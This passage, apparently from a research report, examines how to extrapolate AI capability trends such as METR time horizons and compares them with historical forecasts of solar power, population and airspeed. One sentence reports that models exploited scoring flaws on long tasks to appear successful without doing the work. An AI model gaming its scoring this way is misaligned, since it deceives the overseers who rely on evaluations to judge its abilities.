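| Base and reasoning abilities, both exponential | 54 |

Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison isn't fair. They fitted only the single logistic curve by minimising this kind of error, and their two-part curves have more adjustable numbers than METR's exponential. They also measured every error on the data they used for fitting, which favours flexible curves.

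### Minutes or logarithms

The logistic and exponential fits disagree mainly because they measure errors differently. METR fits its exponential by minimising squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues fit their logistic curve by minimising squared errors in the horizon itself.

Suppose a curve is 20 percent too low for every model. It misses GPT-2's two-second horizon by 0.4 seconds and the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by more than half an hour. Once squared, the second error is over 20 million times as large as the first. The four newest models, from o3 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, would account for about 91 percent of the total squared error, so a curve fitted to horizons in minutes depends mostly on those four. If the curve is fitted to the logarithms of the horizons instead, a 20 percent error counts the same for every model.

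The choice should depend on how uncertain the measurements are. In METR's original estimates, the 95 percent confidence intervals were 2.5 to 10.3 minutes for GPT-4, 28 to 94 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 68 to 281 for GPT-5. Each interval runs from about half the estimate to roughly double it. The errors are therefore roughly proportional to the horizon, so logarithms suit them. Squared errors in minutes would suit measurements that were all uncertain by the same number of minutes, but a five-minute estimate can't be an hour too high.

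Giving recent models more weight can still make sense, because a line through seven years of data can hide a bend in the last few months, and forecasters care most about the latest trend. But the last few months contained very little information. From o3 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the horizon grew by a little over 0.8 of a doubling in 217 days, while the trend of one doubling every 196 days would have given 1.1. That left the last model 15 to 20 percent short of the trend, but its confidence interval ran from less than half to more than twice its estimated horizon. This period had only four imprecise measurements, and even ten fairly precise ones over a single doubling usually aren't enough to distinguish a curve from a straight line.

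### A series of breakthroughs

Ge and colleagues also proposed a reason to expect a plateau. They divided a model's ability into two parts, its base ability and its reasoning. Base ability comes from training on large amounts of text, and reasoning comes from later training to work through problems in writing. In their formula,

*h* = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning),

where γ₁ and γ₂ are fitted numbers, and reasoning is zero for models that don't have it. The two parts multiply because reasoning is of little use without a good base model and makes a good base model much better. Each part follows its own logistic curve.

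They proved a theorem about a simplified version of this idea, in which ability is the product of several identical logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points. Before the first inflection point, every curve grows almost exponentially, so their product does too. Each curve adds little growth after its own inflection point, so the product grows more slowly as each point passes, and it levels off after the last one. From the last inflection point on, the product is at least a quarter of its ceiling.

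With three curves whose inflection points come at times 4, 8 and 12, the growth rate falls in steps:

| Time | Curves past their inflection point | Continuous growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.98 | 0.23 |
| 6 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 14 | 3 | 0.12 | 5.7 |

In noisy data, a series of breakthroughs like this could look like one long exponential until the last of them ran out. Ge and colleagues suggest that something similar has happened with AI. In their account, base ability grew quickly until scaling became too expensive, reasoning then kept the trend going, and growth will stop if no new breakthrough follows.

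However, the simplified version has the wrong shape for METR's data. The logarithm of a logistic curve always bends downward, and so does the sum of several such logarithms. The product's doubling time can therefore only get longer, whereas METR's doubling time got shorter after 2023. The "1 +" in front of reasoning lets the fitted formula avoid this problem. While reasoning is small compared with the 1, its growth barely affects the total, but as reasoning improves, it adds more to the total growth rate. The fitted formula can therefore speed up before it slows down, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

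The two-part fit put the inflection point for base ability at 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026. The second date is exactly a year later than the single logistic curve's inflection point. The two-part forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off.

Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to make a firm forecast themselves. They considered continued exponential growth plausible, and thought that judging whether another breakthrough was coming required knowledge of the field.

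### What newer models showed

The first estimate above the implied ceiling of 200 minutes was already available. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in Ge and colleagues' data, and METR had published its horizon of 289 minutes in December 2025. The confidence interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so the estimate didn't rule out the ceiling.

METR added Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on Ge and colleagues' paper. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR first reported a horizon of about 14.5 hours, then corrected it to 12.0 after finding a mistake in its fitting. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95 percent confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra's own January forecast had been too cautious.

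Part of the jump above the ceiling could come from the new tasks, which had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 percent. The same increase would raise the ceiling from 200 minutes to about five hours, close to the bottom of Opus 4.6's interval. Even after this generous adjustment, the result was hard to reconcile with the single logistic curve.

It was also above METR's long-run trend. At one doubling every 196 days, GPT-2's two seconds in February 2019 would have become just under five hours by February 2026. The exponential forecast would have been closer than the logistic one, but still too low by a factor of about 2.5.

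In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described the expanded task set as nearly saturated. When a model succeeds at almost every task, there are too few failures to pin down the task length at which its success rate drops to half, so the confidence interval extends far above the estimate. Cotra adds that there are few long tasks and that many of their lengths are guesses.

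Cheating adds to the uncertainty. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16 percent of apparent successes illegitimate because the model had exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work.

METR needed longer tasks to continue the series. On 20 November 2026, it published results from Kinniment and colleagues, who tested models on tasks far longer than those in the old set and on more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. That doubling time, about 110 days, is between METR's January estimates for models since 2023 and since 2024. At this pace, the first model with a month-long horizon would arrive a little over seven months after the first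 with a week-long one. Kwa and colleagues had originally expected a month-long horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

These results rule out a ceiling of a few hours. They are also evidence against the two-part fit, in which growth slows markedly by the second half of 2026. But the general idea behind that fit, that growth depends on a series of breakthroughs and will stop if they do, could still be right, because a new breakthrough would also explain why growth continued. Ge and colleagues didn't say in advance what would count as a breakthrough, so their idea is hard to test with data on the total alone.

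### Testing curves on data they haven't seen

A better way to choose between curves is to fit each one to early data and check its predictions against later data. A more flexible curve can fit the early data more closely, but it often predicts the later data less accurately. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested eight curves this way on four measures of AI ability.

The measures were the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The eight curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola. Because Epoch AI used the logarithm of the time horizon, a straight line on that measure means the time horizon grows exponentially, and an exponential curve means it grows even faster.

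Epoch AI first fitted each curve to the time horizons of models released up to January 2024 and used it to predict those of later models. It then added the later models one at a time, refitting the curves after each, until it had used all the data. The main score was the typical error over the following six months. To test the ranking, Epoch AI left out one observation or one short stretch of data at a time and checked whether a different curve came first.

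Three of the four measures had accelerated. On these three, two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. However, several other accelerating curves predicted each measure about equally well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

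The WeirdML index showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Models get only five attempts at each of its problems and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't trained their models for these conditions. The index also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which made a change of pace hard to detect.

The three measures that accelerated consist mainly of programming and mathematics tasks. A computer can check the answers to these tasks, so companies can train models by rewarding correct ones. Progress may not have sped up as much on other work.

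The two-line curve's success is also partly due to hindsight. Epoch AI knew in 2026 that reasoning models were a useful category, but a forecaster in early 2024 had no reason to draw a second line for models that didn't exist yet. For the same reason, the curve can't predict the next change of pace. The recent acceleration that METR found at Anthropic may already be one.

### When the index sped up

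An earlier analysis by Epoch AI looked at the Epoch Capabilities Index alone. It covered 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, of which 17 set a new record. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to these records and found that the fit was best when the lines met on 8 April 2024. The index rose by about 8 points a year before that date and by about 15 points a year afterwards.

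| | Best estimate | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Points per year before the break | 8.3 | 6–11 |
| Points per year after the break | 15.5 | 13–18 |
| Speed-up | 1.85 | 1.3–3.1 |
| Date of the break | April 2024 | March 2023 – August 2024 |

A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI used two standard scores that penalise extra parameters. Both favoured the bent line, the first by a factor of 13.5 and the second by 5.7. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, the bent line scored better in about 90 percent of samples on the first score and about 80 percent on the second. This is fairly good evidence of a speed-up, but it doesn't show that the change was sudden, because Epoch AI did not compare the bent line with a smoothly accelerating curve.

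The estimated date doesn't fit the usual explanation well, because OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024, five months after the estimated break and a few weeks after the end of its confidence interval. The method may have placed the break too early. Epoch AI's later analysis found that reasoning models brought a sudden jump as well as a steeper trend. Connected lines can't include a jump, so they fit one most closely by starting to rise steeply before it happens. The same method put the break in METR's time horizons in October 2024, with a speed-up of 40 percent.

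The scale used to measure task length could also create a bend in the curve. When Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated METR's horizons for 26 AI models, they dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need. They found that difficulty hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models crossed this easier range between March 2023, when GPT-4 was released, and late 2024. That could explain some of the rapid growth in that period, but not the growth since, which has been on the harder part of the scale.

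### Work that is harder to score

These curves all describe tasks with clear instructions and a definite right answer. In the original study, models did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those with little feedback or limited resources, but improved on them at a similar rate. If messier work only shortened the horizon by a constant factor, it would delay each milestone without changing the doubling time.

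In METR's November update, models did poorly on tasks that depend on judgement. METR staff asked them to design new tests for AI systems and found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The designs could be improving without yet being useful, and a count of useful designs would not show it.

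*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such curves with data from inside OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. It compares horizons, meaning the length of task that models complete 80 percent of the time. METR's horizon, as estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, was 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the one at Google.

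The size of this gap matters a great deal for judging what AI can do today. If both horizons double every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 is a delay of about a year and a half. Naam argues that they grow at different rates, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations imply. If that continues, the gap will keep widening, and METR's doubling time will be a poor guide to progress on real work. But four months is only about one doubling at METR's pace, so Naam's evidence on growth is about as thin as the evidence for the June 2025 inflection point.

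### Room for a later plateau

The failure of one curve with a low ceiling is very weak evidence against curves with higher ceilings. In Epoch AI's test, accelerating curves predicted better than a straight line over six months. But none of the eight curves tested levels off, so the test can't show whether a curve with a distant ceiling would have predicted just as well.

If the horizon were now 40 hours, or one work week, and following a logistic curve with a ceiling of 400 hours, it would be only 10 percent below the matching exponential. METR's estimates have typically been uncertain by a factor of two or more, which would hide a gap of that size. Yet at the current pace, the inflection point would be less than a year away.

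Measuring each cause of growth separately could give earlier warning of a slowdown, because a plateau in one cause could be visible while the total is still rising. Ge and colleagues' two-part formula is useful here, even though its forecast failed, because researchers can use it to consider how much of each gain comes from base models, from reasoning or from something new. But outsiders have little of the necessary data, because AI companies publish few details of how they train their models.

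## How well people have extrapolated fast-growing trends

When several curves fit the same data, forecasters have to rely on judgement. Psychologists have studied this kind of judgement for about fifty years and usually find that people underestimate exponential growth, a tendency known as exponential growth bias. Professional forecasters have made the same mistake with real trends, while others have extended a trend that was about to end.

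### Guessing the next numbers

Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published the best-known experiment in 1975. They told people that a pollution index had stood at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years, and asked for its value five years later. Each number is about 2.72 times the one before, so the answer is about 22,000. Most people guessed far too low. According to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, by Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), people extended such series by a constant factor, but typically used less than a fifth of the true exponent. For the pollution index, that would mean multiplying by at most 1.22 each year, which gives at most about 400.

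Any error in the growth factor compounds, so someone whose factor is only 13 percent too low gets half the correct answer after five steps. But a guess of 400 implies a factor 55 percent too low, which is hard to explain by slips in mental arithmetic.

Wagenaar and Timmers also found that people did no better when they saw more data points. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977), errors were considerably lower when the numbers went down instead of up. Many growing quantities have a shrinking counterpart, such as land per person, which halves when population density doubles.

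The 1975 study is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. In *On getting it right by being wrong*, Hamann (2022) called it seriously flawed and complained that researchers cite it more and more. In his view, the study shows how readily even experienced researchers underestimate exponential dynamics. The two follow-up studies came from the same group and used similar tasks, so they aren't independent support. The Covid-19 pandemic prompted new experiments with different designs.

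### Covid-19 case counts

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) asked Americans to estimate the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days, 17 to 21 March 2020. The average guesses rose in nearly a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth over the period by 45.7 percent. Conservatives understated it more than liberals did.

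These people were recalling the news as well as judging a curve. Someone with only a vague memory of the totals might give similar numbers for every day, which would also flatten the line. Two further experiments by Lammers and colleagues make it less likely that vague memory is the whole explanation. In one, they told some participants that people tend to imagine steady growth and that US cases were doubling every three days. Those participants' guesses curved upward more.

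In the other experiment, everyone learned the current total and the three-day doubling time, then guessed the total 15 days ahead. Some participants also had to guess the total for every third day along the way. Their final guesses were 173 percent higher than those of people who guessed only the final total, and the difference came from how they worked out the answer. In both experiments, the people who got help also supported social distancing more strongly.

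### Growth rates and doubling times

In the same month, Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, asked 459 students at Swiss universities about a made-up epidemic. It began with 974 cases and grew by 26 percent a day, reaching about a million cases in 30 days. Social distancing and similar measures would cut the growth to 9 percent a day. Schonger and Sele told some students these growth rates and others the equivalent doubling times of three and eight days. They asked some to estimate numbers of cases and others to estimate how long the epidemic would take to reach a million, all without calculators.

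| Question | Correct answer | Median guess, told the growth rate | Median guess, told the doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days, fast growth | 1,000,000 | 15,000 | 256,000 |
| Cases after 30 days, slow growth | 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Cases avoided by slowing growth | 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 |
| Days to a million cases, fast growth | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Days to a million cases, slow growth | 80 | 90 | 80 |
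| Days gained by slowing growth | 50 | 60 | 50 |

Linear growth of 26 percent of the original cases each day would have produced about 8,600 cases after 30 days. The median guess of 15,000 is much closer to that than to a million. But it also matches exponential growth of 9.5 percent a day, so the median alone can't show whether students extrapolated linearly or used too low an exponential rate.

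*Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) gives two formulas for how people misjudge exponential growth. In the first, people apply only a fraction β of the true exponent, and in the second, their guess is a weighted average of the exponential and linear answers. With a fixed parameter, neither formula fits both median guesses from students who learned the growth rates. The implied β is 0.39 for fast growth and 0.63 for slow growth, while the weight on the exponential answer is below 1 percent for fast growth and 15 percent for slow growth. This suggests that the bias is worse for faster growth, though medians can hide differences between people.

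Doubling times probably help because they make the calculation easier. Something that doubles every three days doubles ten times in thirty days, and many people can double a number ten times in their heads. Given the same growth as a daily rate of 26%, they would have to raise 1.26 to the thirtieth power, which few can do.

Asking about time helped even more. Part of the improvement comes from the question itself, because a large error in cases corresponds to a small error in days. Someone who imagines growth of 20 percent a day instead of 26 will underestimate the cases after 30 days by a factor of more than four, but will predict the millionth case only about eight days late. But this can't explain why fewer people made the error at all. Among students who learned the growth rate, 90 percent underestimated the cases under fast growth, while only 42 percent overestimated the time. For AI,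 this suggests asking forecasters when a system will reach a given level as well as what level it will reach by a given date.

People who knew about the bias still showed it. More than four in five of the students who estimated cases thought that most of the others had guessed too low, yet most of them had guessed too low themselves. *Misperception of Exponential Growth* reports that people in an experiment strongly overestimated the accuracy of their guesses even though they were paid for accurate ones.

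### Charts with a log scale

On a log scale, exponential growth is a straight line, which people should find easier to extend. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021), Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of five imaginary epidemics and asked them to predict the number of cases on day 30. They plotted each epidemic on both an ordinary and a log scale, with a vertical axis that ended at either 1,000 or 10,000 cases.

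With a log scale, people's guesses were close to the correct total for the slowest epidemic, which grew by an average of 31 percent a day. For the next slowest, which averaged 34 percent, guesses were better with a log scale than with an ordinary one. For the three fastest, the log scale clearly helped only when the ordinary chart's axis ran to 10,000, which squashed the early growth against the bottom of the chart. People still guessed too low for these three on either scale.

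Hutzler and colleagues made the daily growth rate fall over time, as it had in the real pandemic, so a volunteer who correctly extended the latest slope on the log chart would have guessed too high. Some of the accurate guesses may therefore have come from people who extended the line too cautiously.

All these experiments tell people the growth rate, or show it to them, and then score their guesses on the assumption that it continues. Real forecasters don't know whether it will. The United States had about 200,000 confirmed cases of COVID-19 at the end of March 2020. If cases had kept doubling every three days, they would have reached about 205 million by the end of April, or roughly three-fifths of the population. The actual count was just over a million. Someone who guessed far below 205 million might have been bad at arithmetic, or might have expected people to change their behaviour.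 Guessing low can therefore be useful in real forecasts, even though these experiments count it as a mistake.

### Solar power and birth rates

Professional forecasters can calculate exponential growth, so when they guess too low, the cause is usually a wrong assumption. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, is a well-known example. In 2009, when the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, the IEA projected 244 gigawatts for 2030, which implied growth of 12 percent a year. Capacity instead grew 40 percent a year and passed that level in 2016. By the end of 2024, it was around 2,000 gigawatts.

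The agency made similar projections for years. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay about people who predict the end of a trend too early, describes a chart that compares these projections with what happened. Each new projection started from the latest high level of yearly installations and assumed that they would soon level off. Constant yearly installations make total capacity grow linearly, so the agency was in effect extending an exponential curve with a straight line.

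The IEA says its scenarios show what would follow from particular government policies and aren't forecasts. Many governments later adopted stronger policies. This is a reasonable defence of a single projection, but it is less convincing for a long run of projections that all missed in the same direction, because that pattern was evidence that policies would keep getting stronger and solar panels cheaper.

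The United Nations has had similar trouble projecting falling birth rates. Astral Codex Ten describes repeated UN projections in which the decline slows at once, while actual rates keep falling. In 2019, the UN projected that South Korean women would have about 1.1 children each in the early 2020s, close to the level of the late 2010s. The rate was already 0.84 in 2020 and fell to 0.72 in 2023.

The UN had reason to expect South Korea's birth rate to stop falling. Birth rates in several European countries had recovered from very low levels. The Czech rate rose from 1.13 in 1999 to 1.83 in 2021. A birth rate also can't fall below zero, so any decline must slow eventually. South Korea's rate did rise slightly in 2024, to 0.75, but the UN had expected the decline to stop sooner, and it couldn't have worked out the date from past birth rates alone.

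### Forecasts of AI progress

People forecasting AI progress have also tended to underestimate it in recent years. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of how well AI models would do on several benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition problems for school students, on which the best model then scored about 7 percent. The forecasters expected 12.7 percent by June 2022, but a Google model reached 50.3 percent. In log-odds, the gain was about four times as large as they had expected.

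Not every result exceeded its forecast. On a test of recognising images subtly altered to fool the model, the best score was 66.6 percent, below the forecast of 70.4 percent.

Steinhardt repeated the exercise the following year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews both rounds. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, missed by the widest margins and continued to guess low in the second year. Machine learning researchers improved. The best-calibrated forecasts came from Steinhardt and the public forecasting site Metaculus.

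The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored their answers to 38 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. Across all subjects, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate.

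Both groups expected slower AI progress than occurred. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the results that language models later achieved on three benchmarks. Two of these are MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long texts.

| Benchmark | Experts | Superforecasters |
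|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |

Events given a 9 percent chance should happen about one time in eleven, so a forecaster isn't necessarily wrong when one does. The same improvement in language models raised the scores on all three benchmarks, so the table is closer to one surprise than to three. Multiplying the three probabilities, which gives about 1 in 740 for the superforecasters and 1 in 43 for the experts, would be right only if the benchmarks were independent. The table is decent evidence that the experts understood AI progress better than the superforecasters did, but much weaker evidence of how far either group will miss next time.

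Ajeya Cotra knew the field well but still guessed too low. On 14 January 2026, she forecast that the longest time horizon on software tasks like METR's would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. The record was then about five hours, and the long-run trend would have taken it to somewhat less than 20 by the end of the year. She set her median above that trend because growth might have sped up.

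METR then estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. One more doubling in ten months would have been enough to reach Cotra's median forecast. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she wrote that she did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, but the model had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and four of them reliably. She no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December. Her new guess for the horizon was more than 100 hours.

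In METR's November results, the best models could complete tasks of about 40 hours, or one work week. That is 1.7 times the median of Cotra's January forecast and at its 80th percentile, but well below half of her revised figure. If the task length doubled every 3.6 months, it would grow by only about another quarter by the end of December. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so these comparisons are rough. They suggest that Cotra was right to raise her forecast in February but probably raised it too far.

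Others had overestimated the pace of progress from the start. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the *AI 2027* scenario, they found that progress in 2025 had been about two-thirds to three-quarters as fast as the scenario predicted.

### An infinite population in 2026

The most famous forecast to extend a growth curve too far appeared in the journal *Science* in 1960. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot gathered 24 estimates of world population covering about two thousand years and fitted this formula, where *N* is the population in billions and *t* is the year:

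*N* = 179/(2026.87 − *t*)^0.99.

This is hyperbolic growth. The denominator reaches zero late in 2026, when the predicted population becomes infinite. The paper's title gave the date as Friday, 13 November 2026. The exact date was partly a joke, since the fit left an uncertainty of more than five years either way and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

The percentage growth rate is 0.99/(2026.87 − *t*), which rises as the date approaches. It is almost exactly proportional to the population, with each additional billion people adding a little over half a percentage point to yearly growth. Von Foerster and his colleagues had a reason to expect growth to speed up as the population grew. Animals compete for food, but people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at overcoming hunger and disease. This pattern fitted the population figures well for most of history.

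| Year | Formula (billions) | Growth rate by the formula | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.5 | 0.8% | 1.6 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 1.5% | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 1.9% | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 2.7% | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 3.7% | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 5.9% | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 14% | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 96 | 53% | 8.2 |

The actual population stayed above the paper's curve for three decades after publication, until the mid-1990s. Anyone who checked the forecast in 1975 or 1990 could have concluded that it was too low.

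The population growth rate showed the formula's error much earlier. It peaked at a little over 2 percent a year in the 1960s and then fell, while the formula required it to keep rising. By 1980, it was clearly below the formula's 2.1 percent, and it is now under 1 percent. Since the mid-1970s, the world has added a billion people about every 12 years, which is close to linear growth.

The formula failed because a larger and more productive population no longer meant faster population growth. Better medicine and more food had raised growth by keeping people alive, but death rates can only fall so far. As more children survived, more girls went to school, and contraception spread, parents chose to have smaller families. Women had about five children each in the early 1960s and have about 2.25 now.

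Basic biology also rules out the last years of the forecast. Women of childbearing age make up about a quarter of the population. Even if every one of them had a baby every year and nobody died, the population would grow by only about 25 percent a year, and the formula predicts faster growth than that from late 2022. Von Foerster and his colleagues knew the population couldn't become infinite. They wanted to show that the trend had to break, and they argued for deliberate control of the birth rate.

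Demographers of the time did better by tracking births and deaths instead of total population. In 1958, the UN projected about 6.3 billion people for the year 2000, which was within about 2 percent of the actual figure, while the formula was about 12 percent too high. The UN's approach has worked well for the world population, though it has missed for some countries, such as South Korea.

### Airspeed records

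The official speed record for aircraft rose from 204 kilometres per hour in 1913 to 3,331 in 1965, doubling four times, or once every 13 years on average. Propeller planes had reached 755 kilometres per hour by 1939, and jets then took over. A forecaster who plotted the records on a log scale in 1965 would have seen half a century of fairly steady growth that had continued through the change from propellers to jets.

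If that trend in aircraft speed records had continued, an aircraft would have flown faster than a satellite in low orbit by about 2005, and the record would be roughly 88,000 kilometres per hour in 2026. The actual record is still the 3,530 kilometres per hour that the American SR-71 spy plane reached in 1976.

Astral Codex Ten attributes the plateau in aircraft speeds to a technical limit on the last generation of engines and a lack of economic or political will to develop anything better. Faster planes were also very expensive, because air friction would heat them enough to weaken ordinary aluminium. Demand for them was limited, since satellites took over much of the work of spy planes and most airline passengers preferred cheap tickets to supersonic flights.

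The result also depended on how the record was defined. The official record excludes spacecraft and the X-15, a rocket plane that another aircraft carried aloft and released. The X-15 flew at 7,274 kilometres per hour in 1967, and spacecraft go several times faster. Someone who wanted to know how fast people would be able to travel would have reached a different conclusion from someone tracking planes that take off from a runway.

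Jets arrived in time to keep airspeed rising, but no practical successor followed them. It is therefore risky to expect, as Kurzweil did for computing, that a new technology will always keep a trend going.

### Are these cases typical?

People remember these cases because each one makes a point. Astral Codex Ten lists the solar and birth-rate projections in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame", along with the Ge and colleagues forecast of a plateau in AI time horizons. An essay with the opposite aim could list forecasts that wrongly assumed growth would continue, such as those of infinite populations and supersonic airliners. The number of examples on each side would only reflect how hard each author had searched.

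A fairer test would pick trends at random and see what happened next. The closest example is a series of forecasting competitions organised by the statistician Spyros Makridakis. For the fourth, held in 2018, the organisers drew 100,000 data series at random from a collection of 900,000 in business, economics, population and other fields. Comparing the accuracy of three simple methods tests whether trends continue. The first extends the latest trend in full, the second assumes no further trend, and the third, called damping, lets the trend fade.

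| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Extend the trend in full | 13.8% |
| Assume no further trend | 13.1% |
| Let the trend fade | 12.7% |

Damping makes each period's expected growth the previous period's multiplied by φ, a number just below one. The total expected growth over *h* periods is φ + φ² + … + φ^*h* times the latest trend. If φ is 0.9, the forecast for ten periods includes 5.9 periods' worth of growth instead of ten, and the total can never exceed nine. On average, forecasts were more accurate when they assumed a trend would weaken, and extending the trend in full did worse than ignoring it.

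This is the best evidence in favour of forecasters who expect growth to slow, but it applies only loosely to AI. Most of the series weren't growing fast, and the longest forecasts covered six years, while many covered only months. The competition also didn't test exponential extrapolation directly, because the method that extended trends in full drew straight lines.

Trends in technology costs have been more persistent. In a 2013 paper, Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues used data on the costs of 62 technologies to test different forecasting rules. They made forecasts from earlier dates, using only the data available by then, and compared them with what followed. Forecasts that assumed costs would fall by a constant percentage each year were almost as accurate as those from the best rule they tested, in which costs depend on how much of a product has been made so far.

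Farmer and François Lafond later worked out how large the errors of such forecasts should be. Suppose that the logarithm of a technology's cost changes by a fixed amount each year plus a random shock with standard deviation *k*. A forecaster who estimates the trend from *m* past changes and looks τ years ahead faces two kinds of error. The future shocks add a variance of *k*²τ, and the uncertainty in the trend itself adds *k*²τ²/*m*. The typical error on the log scale is therefore

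*k*√(τ + τ²/*m*).

With yearly shocks of 15 percent and 15 past changes, the standard deviation of the forecast error, in natural logs, is 0.39 five years ahead and 0.61 ten years ahead. Forecasts should therefore typically be off by a factor of about 1.5 at five years and 1.8 at ten. Farmer and Lafond tested the approach on the past costs of 53 technologies and found errors of roughly the expected size.

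That sample isn't fully random either. People keep long records of technologies that succeed, so ones that stalled early are probably missing. The sample also covers only falling costs, not other kinds of progress such as the speed of aircraft. But the technologies weren't chosen because their trends had surprised anyone, so they are a better guide than famous failures.

The two samples support different forecasts because they contain different kinds of series. A forecaster who knows only a series' recent trend should expect that trend to fade, while one who knows that the series tracks the cost of an established technology has good reason to extend the exponential. AI capability is more like the second case, although its record is shorter and there is less agreement on how to measure it. Nobody has assembled a comparably broad sample of AI forecasts. The tournaments are the nearest substitute,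 since the organisers chose the questions before anyone knew the answers, but they cover only a few years in which language models happened to improve very quickly.

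## How much early data should change a forecast

A forecaster who knows how similar trends have usually gone still has to decide how far the early data on a new one should move the forecast. Bayes' rule gives the answer. For two rival hypotheses,

odds after the data = odds before the data × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. If linear and exponential growth predict the early data equally well, the ratio is one and the odds between them don't change. In that case, early flatness is not evidence of either slow growth or a coming takeoff.

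### What a short series is worth

If the growth really is exponential, ten measurements with 10 percent noise, as in the earlier worked example, typically favour an exponential over a straight line by a factor of about *e*^(*z*²/2), where *z* is the curvature in standard errors.

| Doublings in the data | Typical likelihood ratio | Belief in the exponential, starting from 50% | Belief, starting from 1% |
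|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 56% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 50 | 98% | 34% |
| 3 | billions | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

After two doublings, an optimist and a sceptic can both read the chart correctly and still disagree because they started with different expectations. No real data should shift the odds between exponential and linear growth by a factor of billions, since the chance of a measurement error is far larger than one in a billion. Still, after three doublings, linear growth is no longer a plausible explanation.

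The same rule applies to a score stuck at zero. Under the log-odds extrapolation, agents would have had about an 80 percent chance of passing no tasks on the Remote Labor Index in autumn 2024, compared with 100 percent if they had no ability at all. The likelihood ratio is 0.8, so someone who gave the two possibilities even odds should have lowered the probability of hidden growth only from 50 to 44 percent after seeing a zero.

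### When "it is still early" runs out

A forecast of exponential growth can be tested if it states a starting level and a doubling time, because these imply a date by which the growth should be visible. Without those numbers, a believer can dismiss one flat year after another, since each is only weak evidence against the forecast, and nothing could ever prove it wrong.

Suppose AI systems succeed at 0.01 percent of some kind of task, and the rate doubles every year. It passes a visible 1 percent after log₂(100) = 6.6 years and 10 percent within ten. Someone who gives the systems a fresh test of 240 tasks every year should expect these results:

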